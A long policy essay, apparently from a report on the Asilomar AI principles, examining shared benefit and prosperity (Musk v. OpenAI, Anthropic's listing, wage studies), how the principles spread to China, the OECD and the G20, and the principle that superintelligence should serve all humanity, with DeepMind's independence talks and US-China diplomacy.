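Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and breaching a charitable trust, the duty to use charitable gifts for the purpose the donors intended. He had given OpenAI $38 million. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his own stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over as much as $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, so the case directly concerned who should own the proceeds of AI.

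OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit company when he hoped to run it, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own lab. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

The emails support much of this defence. Musk himself registered a public benefit corporation in September 2017 as a possible new home for OpenAI, and in December 2018 he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". But the need for a for-profit arm does not settle how much its investors should be allowed to keep. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, while the cap was in force. OpenAI has since raised far more, including $122 billion in a single round in 2026. Investors might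 have refused to supply that much on capped terms, but nobody knows because OpenAI did not try to raise it that way.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years from the time he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered questions only about timing, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). The court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, so OpenAI's win is not evidence that it kept its founding promise.

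### Anthropic's listing and the promises to give

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It was never a charity and never capped its investors' returns. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest such sale on record.

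A stock listing spreads ownership a little. Before November, hardly anyone outside the technology and investment industries could buy a share in Anthropic, and now pension funds and people with modest savings can. But the company sold only a stake of about 5%, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of household-held shares. OpenAI has also applied to list. When it filed in June, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors have since shown less interest than the company expected.

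Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for one recent quarter at $13.5 billion. Much of the wealth from AI therefore consists of shares whose prices depend on profits that investors expect later, though the owners can sell those shares and spend the proceeds now.

Several of them have promised to give most of it away. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. In 2012 Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their fortunes. Altman signed it in 2024, though he has said he owns no shares in OpenAI.

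These promises have little legal force. The Giving Pledge's organizers call it a moral commitment and not a contract. The Anthropic founders' announcement names no recipient and no deadline, so it is hard to see who could sue them if they changed their minds. An employee can make a firmer commitment by moving shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charities, because the donor cannot legally take the shares back.

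The Giving Pledge's history is discouraging. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found that only one couple among the living original signatories of 2010 had given away half their wealth. The rest may still do so, since the pledge allows them to give in their wills. But most of those who were still billionaires had become much richer since 2010.

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, proposed a binding alternative in which AI companies would sign a contract to donate part of any profits above an extremely high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Signing would cost a company almost nothing unless it became richer than any company in history. No leading lab is known to have signed such a contract.

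### Wages and jobs

Most people live on wages and own few shares or none, so AI's effect on pay matters more to them than any foundation does. The best study of that effect so far comes from Denmark. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was expected to affect with official records of their earnings. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Workers who used AI saved about 3% of their time, but only 3 to 7% of that gain showed up as higher pay.

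Young American workers seem to have done worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study compared workers within the same firms, so an employer's bad year cannot explain the result.

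In March 2026 Anthropic's economists reported a similar pattern. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. The decline was barely statistically significant, and the company has an interest in the subject. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had found that pay was rising in exposed occupations that reward experience.

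Together, these studies suggest that by early 2026 AI had had little effect on the average worker's pay and had probably made it harder to get a first job in fields such as programming. They do not show AI's gains reaching workers broadly. They also cover the AI of 2023 to 2025, which could do much less unsupervised work than the agents that companies now use.

### Access against ownership

If cheap access itself shares prosperity, it matters much less who owns the AI companies. Earlier inventions provide good evidence for this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created since the Second World War, and that consumers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. AI may be following the same path. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would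 want to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it.

The opposing view is that ownership decides who gains. A person can have an excellent free chatbot and still be unable to pay the rent. Companies can also withdraw free access or fill it with advertisements, whereas owners have a legal right to a share of the profits. Roman Yampolskiy, in the institute's discussion of principle 14, expected that early access to superior tools would turn "the rich into super-rich" and help dictators hold on to power. Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if machines can replace human labour completely, nearly all income will go to their owners, and only taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

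The disagreement depends mostly on whether people can still sell their work. Nordhaus's consumers had jobs and spent their wages on the cheaper goods. As long as people have wages, low prices are likely to spread the gains from AI more widely than charity would. If AI takes over most paid work, low prices will not help people who have no income, and they will need either shares or public payments. OpenAI seems to accept at least part of this argument, since in April 2026 it proposed a public fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. No government has created such a fund large enough to matter.

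### Verdicts on principles 14 and 15

The Shared Benefit principle (14) has been kept so far, because hundreds of millions of people now use free tools that did not exist in 2017. The weak point is the gap between rich and poor countries, which was widening in late 2025. Providing electricity and internet connections would probably do more to close it than releasing another free chatbot.

Shared Prosperity (15) cannot be tested yet because its wording is too vague, most of the wealth is still in unsold shares, and the largest promises to give it away have no deadline. One commitment in this area was specific enough to judge. In 2019 OpenAI promised that all returns above a cap would go to its nonprofit, and in 2025 it dropped that promise.

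## How the principles spread to China and to intergovernmental bodies, 2017 to 2019

The Asilomar principles promise benefits to "all humanity", but the people who agreed on them were mostly Americans and Europeans. Some of them noticed this at the time. In his notes for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described their worry that rival teams close to superintelligence would skip safety tests. Regulation might prevent this within one country, but preventing it between countries would take cooperation. Several attendees had good contacts in their own governments but realized they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked any Chinese or Russian AI scientists who read his blog to get in touch.

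China had a slight presence through Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, whom Conn's programme lists on a panel about automation and work. But Ng was based in California, and a single Baidu employee could not speak for Chinese research.

### Tokyo and the translators

The first attempt to broaden participation took place in Tokyo in October 2017. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* describes the event as continuing in the spirit of Puerto Rico and Asilomar. About 100 people attended, including Jaan Tallinn of FLI, and more than half came from Japan and nearby countries. In the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, the organizers observed that most such initiatives were Western, and mainly from English-speaking countries.

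The meeting produced a short declaration, the University of Tokyo's *Tokyo Statement*, which urges approaching the challenges of AI "in a spirit of cooperation, not competition". This goes beyond Asilomar principle 5, which permits competition as long as nobody skimps on safety. The statement also calls for AI to fit "the values of the communities in which it will be deployed", whereas principle 23 refers to widely shared ethical ideals. The two standards could conflict if a community's values are unusual.

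FLI invited a speaker on China to its next conference, in January 2019. In *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, Tse (2019) presented bilingual slides on how countries might coordinate. He took the title from a Chinese diplomatic slogan. He also translated into Chinese the sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter about the risk that the late stages of AGI development become a race without time for safety precautions.

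The Asilomar principles themselves were available in Chinese, though readers did not always get the same principles. A course page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's list, and three of its translations change the meaning:

- The heading of principle 5, "Race Avoidance", becomes "avoiding competition", although the sentence below it still concerns safety standards.
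- Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The Chinese version warns against assumptions that are too high, which would encourage a reader to expect less of AI.
- Principle 23 loses both "should" and "only". A restriction on why anyone may develop superintelligence turns into a statement of what superintelligence is for.

### Zeng's comparison of 27 lists

The best-documented way the Asilomar principles reached Beijing was through Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu compared 27 sets of principles from non-profits, governments and companies, listing Asilomar first. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and collaboration, used software to find words with similar meanings, and counted how often the words appeared in each set.

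Some words were hard to count because their meaning varied between lists. "Race" in the Asilomar principles refers to competition between researchers or nations, so Zeng and his co-authors put it under collaboration. In a trade union's list it refers to skin colour and belongs under fairness. FLI uses "self-improvement" for a danger in machines, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence uses it for something it expects of its members. Zeng and his co-authors had evidently read the Asilomar clauses on racing and self-improvement closely.

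Zeng and colleagues found that most of the 27 sets of principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence, and recommended long-term planning for both. They also argued against adopting any single set, because each had gaps that others could fill. A research centre under China's Ministry of Science and Technology supported the work.

### Four texts in four weeks

Between 22 May and 17 June 2019, four bodies issued principles of their own.

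The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, was the first intergovernmental body to adopt AI principles. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its 36 members adopted them along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, unions and universities met four times to prepare for the draft, which an OECD committee then wrote. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects governments to do their best to carry it out.

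Three days later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, released 15 principles, with Zeng as lead drafter. The academy's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists Peking and Tsinghua universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the endorsers. CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019) adds an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. These organizations put their own names to the text, which no company did at Asilomar. Zeng told the state news agency that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society" (Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019)).

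The trade and digital ministers of the G20, the group of the largest economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. G20 (2019) takes its principles from the OECD's and describes them as "non-binding". The ministers "support" the OECD's five principles but only "take note" of its recommendations to governments. China and Russia are in the G20, so their ministers backed principles that include respect for "human rights and democratic values".

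A Chinese committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up in March issued the last set, eight Governance Principles. New America (2019), which published a translation, names the committee's seven members. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was the chair, and the other members included Zeng and executives from the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. The principles have official standing as advice from a ministry's experts, but they carry no penalties and have no list of adherents.

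| Topic | Asilomar (2017) | OECD | Beijing | G20 | Chinese committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | No | "avoid malicious AI race" | No | No |
| Shared benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | No | Only a general rule against harming people | No | Only a general ban on "malicious application" |
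| Self-improving AI | Strict controls | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity | No | Study its risks and plan for the long term | No | Only the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |

Shared benefit is the only one of the five topics that all the later drafters kept, and they made it more specific. The Beijing drafters wanted AI to reach people whom developers easily neglect. The Chinese committee called for smaller gaps between regions. The OECD recommended that governments work to make sure the benefits "are broadly and fairly shared", whereas principle 15 doesn't assign that work to anyone in particular. But the G20 ministers, whose governments had the most AI wealth to share, only took note of the half of the OECD text containing this recommendation, without supporting it.

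Much less of Race Avoidance, principle 5, carried over into the Beijing principles, which warn against a "malicious" race but do not define the word. Most of the corner-cutting since 2022 was hasty rather than malicious, so a lab could have done it without breaching this clause. The Beijing text also calls for cooperation on governance in general, while principle 5 concerns cooperation between development teams on safety standards.

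The other three texts treat competition as healthy. The Chinese committee wanted it to be "open and orderly". The OECD told governments to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI" and hoped that companies would come to compete on trustworthiness. This was an early official version of the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei later defended. Both have the weakness that customers can reward a company for safety only if they can tell which products are safe.

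The lack of a clause on weapons is easier to excuse, because governments were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations and trade ministers would not normally discuss them.

The most revealing change is in how the two Chinese texts treat superintelligence, because Zeng worked on both. He was lead drafter of the May text, which encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence by name, but in June he put his name to a text that mentions neither, as one of seven committee members. The last principle of the June text does call for research on future risks from more advanced AI, but a reader could take that to mean near-term systems, such as better facial recognition. No public record shows who wanted the milder wording. Perhaps a text for a ministry had to sound less speculative than one from a research institute.

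Later documents also covered matters that the Asilomar principles had left out. The Beijing principles urge caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment and provide for people to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. The OECD requires one of its committees to report on how governments have implemented the Recommendation.

### Borrowing, shared authors or common sources

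The Future of Life Institute describes the Asilomar principles as among the earliest and most influential sets of principles for governing AI. They were early, but their influence is harder to establish, because two groups working independently would both write that AI should be safe and respect privacy. Unusual clauses that reappear in later documents are better evidence of influence, because they are less likely to have been written independently. The unusual clauses at Asilomar were the ones on racing, arms races, self-improvement and superintelligence.

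By this test, the Beijing principles show the strongest evidence of some Asilomar influence. Two of the four topics reappear in them, and their lead drafter had analysed the Asilomar list five months earlier. Both texts also say that AI should benefit "as many people as possible".

But Zeng could have taken the subjects of AGI and a competitive race from OpenAI's charter, which covers both and was among the 27 sets of principles he compared. His paper also put forward his own idea that principles should consider humans and future AI together, as living systems. His later slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), present FLI's "Beneficial AI" as one school of thought among many, with his own "Harmonious AI" as another. Asilomar was probably one of several sources for the Beijing principles rather than their model.

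The OECD's experts had access to the Asilomar list. The OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter in a 2019 book, includes it in a table of more than two dozen guidelines, next to the Tokyo Statement. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind are on the OECD's list of its expert group and also appear in the Asilomar group photograph. The expert group had two Russian members but nobody from China, so it closed only half of the gap that Alexander had described.

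The OECD's experts probably arrived independently at the one sentence that closely resembles an Asilomar principle. Principle 6 holds that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and the OECD wrote "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Engineers have long used the word "lifecycle", and the OECD's experts had a subgroup to work out what it meant for AI. None of Asilomar's unusual clauses appear in the OECD text, even though two Asilomar participants were involved, which suggests that the experts knew about Asilomar's long-term concerns and left them out.

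The G20 ministers copied the OECD's principles almost word for word, and their text shows no separate influence from Asilomar. Zeng is the only documented link between Asilomar and the Chinese committee.

### What dozens of lists have in common

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents and found that the five most common themes were transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, and no theme appeared in all 84. Solidarity, the theme closest to sharing wealth with people who lose their jobs, appeared in only six.

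Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard studied a smaller group of 36 prominent documents and reported in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* that the documents were converging on eight themes (Fjeld and Srikumar 2020). The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic lists these as privacy, fairness, safety, accountability, transparency, human control over the technology, the professional duties of the people who build it, and respect for human values. Many of the documents covered all eight.

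Seven of these eight themes have a fairly close counterpart among Asilomar principles 6 to 17, and almost any drafter would have included them. The exception is fairness and non-discrimination. The conference discussed biased algorithms, but no Asilomar principle deals with them, whereas all four texts of 2019 mention fairness or discrimination. Neither survey found convergence on racing, self-improvement or superintelligence, the subjects that set Asilomar apart, and other drafters mostly ignored them.

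This weakens the claim that Asilomar set the pattern for the lists that followed, but it does not prove that the unusual clauses had no effect. A survey that counts themes gives a company's brochure the same weight as a declaration by 42 governments, and an idea can matter a great deal to a few people without appearing in many documents.

### Revisions since 2019

In 2020, the G20's digital ministers strengthened their commitment slightly by supporting both halves of the OECD text, including the recommendations they had previously only noted. But each country promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities" (Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*). Under that wording, a government could cite its own priorities as a reason not to share the benefits of AI broadly.

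In China, the members of the 2019 committee have since spoken more bluntly than they did in the committee's text. Zeng's institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, published *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which anticipates that artificial minds will exceed human intelligence and that people will probably no longer be at the top. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng has since warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he and Xue Lan now help lead a Chinese AI safety association. The contacts in China that people at Asilomar lacked in 2017 now exist.

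The OECD has revised its Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 it added material on misinformation, misuse and the environment. By then, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2024), 47 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, up from 42 at the start.

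Two of the 2024 changes bring the OECD closer to the meetings of 2015 and 2017. The OECD now says people should have the means to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, a subject the Puerto Rico research agenda called control. It also now asks "different AI actors", including suppliers and users, to cooperate in dealing with risks. These actors could include rival labs, but the wording mainly suggests cooperation between a company and its suppliers and business customers.

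The revised text still has nothing on racing, autonomous weapons, self-improving AI or superintelligence. The omission was probably deliberate, because the review behind the revision, OECD (2024), included governments' views on the main risks of advanced AI. The next review is due in May 2029.

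## Superintelligence for all humanity, not one state or company

Most AI principles written after Asilomar don't mention superintelligence, but AI companies have since made it an explicit goal. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs that June. Nobody has built superintelligence yet. The Common Good principle (23) concerns whose interests it should serve.

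Nick Bostrom proposed almost the same principle, under the same name, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Asilomar version adds the closing words "rather than one state or organization". Bostrom wanted people to agree on the principle early, while nobody knew who would gain by ignoring it. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, made the same argument after the conference. *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes him comparing the situation to a "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair rule is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. Greene hoped to establish the norm "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

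When the Asilomar Principles were published in January 2017, people already had some idea who might lead in AI. Google had owned DeepMind for three years, and six months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI.

### Signs of a breach before superintelligence exists

The principle covers how people develop superintelligence, so their plans and their arrangements for controlling it already count as evidence of whether they are following the principle. A judgement made only after someone had built a superintelligence would come too late to be useful. People can follow some of the principle's four parts while violating others.

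- **Widely shared ethical ideals.** A developer would breach this part by training its most capable systems to follow the views of one owner or one ruling party.
- **The benefit of all humanity.** A plan to reserve the main gains for a particular group would be a breach. Uneven access at the start would not, since no developer could reach everyone at once.
- **Not for one state.** A government would breach this part by making its own supremacy the purpose of the technology. Being first is not enough. Greene expected AI's power to "land in the hands of some nation first", and took the idea of a common good to mean that this nation would not own it.
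- **Not for one organization.** The wording concerns who benefits, but whoever controls a superintelligence will decide that. The best early sign of a breach is therefore a company whose owners could use the system as they liked, with no outsider able to overrule them.

### Whose ideals?

The clearest example of one owner's views affecting a model comes from xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that its chatbot Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI changed the chatbot's instructions within days.

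Governments have also tried to influence the output of AI models. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The Chinese rules apply much more broadly, because the American order covers only what the government buys.

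Some labs have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic write the rules for an experimental model. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, and changed some of the rules as a result. These are small samples, and the companies decided what to ask and which answers to adopt.

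It is hard to say whether any of this breaches the principle, because the Asilomar drafters deliberately did not list the ideals. A Chinese official could reply that hundreds of millions of people share his party's values, and the text doesn't specify how many people must share an ideal for it to count as widely shared.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders worried about control by one organization before anyone wrote principle 23. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained an agreement on ethics and safety. Hal Hodson reported in 2019, in The Economist's magazine *1843*, that this agreement would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Google never said who was on the board. An oversight meeting at SpaceX in August 2015 led to nothing lasting, and the founders began to look for stronger protection. Google announced the same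 month that it would reorganize itself as Alphabet, a holding company with separate subsidiaries, which made it a good time for the founders to ask for a different status.

DeepMind's founders had a plan for independence, code-named Project Mario. Mallaby (2026) describes it in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind written with unusual access to the company. The founders proposed a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a contested vote without at least two independents. A company constitution based on principle 23 would require a similar arrangement.

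Some of the talks took place at the Asilomar conference in January 2017, which leaders of both companies attended. Participants agreed there that superintelligence should not serve one organization. During the same conference, two groups of participants privately discussed whether one organization would give up control of a leading lab.

Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman also persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards spinning DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £470 million for 2018, so at that rate Hoffman's money would have lasted less than two years.

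Google refused, and in May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. According to the newspaper, DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Instead, they got oversight by a Google review council made up mostly of the company's senior executives.

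Principle 23 gave DeepMind's founders no leverage, mainly because they had already sold the company to Google. They needed Google's consent to make DeepMind independent, and they relied on Google for money and computing power. Their only real threat was to resign and start again, which would have meant leaving behind their software and probably many of their colleagues. No company had endorsed the principle. It also does not restrict who may own a lab, so Google's executives could agree with all of it and still refuse to let DeepMind leave.

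Secrecy weakened the principle further. A public norm works mostly by embarrassing people who ignore it, and hardly anyone outside the two companies knew what the founders had asked for. A clause requiring independent directors at any lab building superintelligence would have given the founders a specific rule to cite. But it would have been hard to get the required 90% approval for such a clause in a room with many employees of large technology companies.

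Independence from Google might not have satisfied the principle either. A board with three DeepMind members could have ended up serving DeepMind's founders, and Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race". The three independent members would have needed enough knowledge and courage to oppose him as well as Google.

Since then Google has drawn DeepMind closer. It merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind's chief executive, and nobody else took it. Google said his new role was expanded and focused on science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power from London to California and reduced the lab's independence. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend.

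Other labs have done more to limit their owners. Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders told Musk that they shared this fear but did not want a structure that would let him become a dictator either. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company, at least on paper. Anthropic gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot overrule him.

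### National plans since 2017

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan presented AI as a new focus of international competition and a way to protect national security. It also called for China to take part in global governance of AI and to work with other countries on common problems, but it set no deadline for this cooperation.

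Chinese leaders later talked more about humanity. Some Chinese experts had referred to humanity in the 2019 principles, and in October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative that would give every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an Asilomar participant, chaired a commission created by Congress that concluded in March 2021 that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, but it also discussed AI's risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government also sponsored a United Nations resolution in 2024 on spreading AI's benefits and supported the other's resolution.

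In the same month as the nuclear agreement, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was only advice, but it is the proposal that comes closest to a direct breach of principle 23. The original Manhattan Project gave one state a monopoly on a decisive weapon, which is the outcome that the principle's words "rather than one state" were meant to prevent.

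In January 2025 Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His order gave human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as reasons. At the Paris AI summit the next month, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI and the United States declined to.

The contrast was sharpest in July 2025. On 23 July the White House published *Winning the Race*, an action plan with more than 90 measures. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and promises that victory will bring a golden age of human flourishing, prosperity and security "for the American people". Other countries appear mainly as rivals or as allies who would buy American chips, models and software as a package.

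Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, which is almost a paraphrase of principle 23. He offered to share Chinese technology and experience, especially with poorer countries. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

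Li's wording is much closer to the principle, but it is weak evidence of what China would do with a superintelligence. A country that is behind has good reasons to want shared rules and technology because it gains from both. China has not withdrawn its 2017 goal of leading the world by 2030. Countries that adopt Chinese systems could also come to depend on Chinese suppliers, just as buyers of the American package could depend on American ones.

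### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The Beijing summit in May produced new channels for consultation. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, was more cautious. Its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of these channels as uncertain.

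The September summit in Washington was more productive. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" and the American text calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

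Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". That week he told the United Nations that the American government would replace it with "super intelligence" in all its documents, as *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports. The new name covers everything from spam filters to the most advanced models, so an official who promises to lead the world in Super Intelligence may mean ordinary software. This makes American policy on real superintelligence harder to identify.

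The two leaders described the purpose of the talks differently. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September meeting, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). He also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But both leaders rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, so they differ less in practice than in their speeches.

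Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI there, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview after the meeting in which Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

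Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would help everyone, because an accident with a very capable model could harm people far from the country that built it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The announced agenda is about avoiding disasters and misunderstandings, and none of the agreements made public so far deals with who would control a superintelligence or share in its gains.

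### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known argument that an American-led victory would serve everyone in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI first and use it to gain a clear military advantage. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with a growing group of countries if they supported it and did not compete with it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

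The argument for a democracy going first is that somebody will probably build superintelligence, and whoever does so first may become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. If that is a government, it matters a great deal whether it can be restrained at home. In a democracy, voters can remove leaders, judges can stop them and journalists can expose them. China's leaders face much weaker checks and already use AI for surveillance and censorship. A comfortable lead would also give the democracies time to test their systems properly, whereas in a close race neither side could risk the delay. Principle 23 does not forbid one state from building superintelligence first, provided that it does so for everyone.

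But each side can say the same about itself. Chinese officials can argue that an American monopoly would be the real danger to humanity, and cite a White House plan with "dominance" in its first sentence. They can add that China offers to share its technology with poor countries and publishes its best models for anyone to download. If both governments believe humanity needs them to win, both will race, and they will lose the time for testing that the lead was supposed to provide.

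This reply does not prove that the two claims are equally good. Courts and elections are real safeguards, and anyone who had to choose one government to hold this much power would have good reasons to prefer one that could lose an election. But they mainly protect that country's own citizens. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there, and American voters could democratically decide to keep the gains for themselves.

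Max Tegmark of FLI disputed an earlier step in the argument. In *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month as Amodei's essay, he argued that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so a race to build it has no winner. If he is right, it makes little difference which country builds it first. As in the dispute over pausing, much depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, so he seems less sure than he was in 2024 that a lead would provide enough time for that work.

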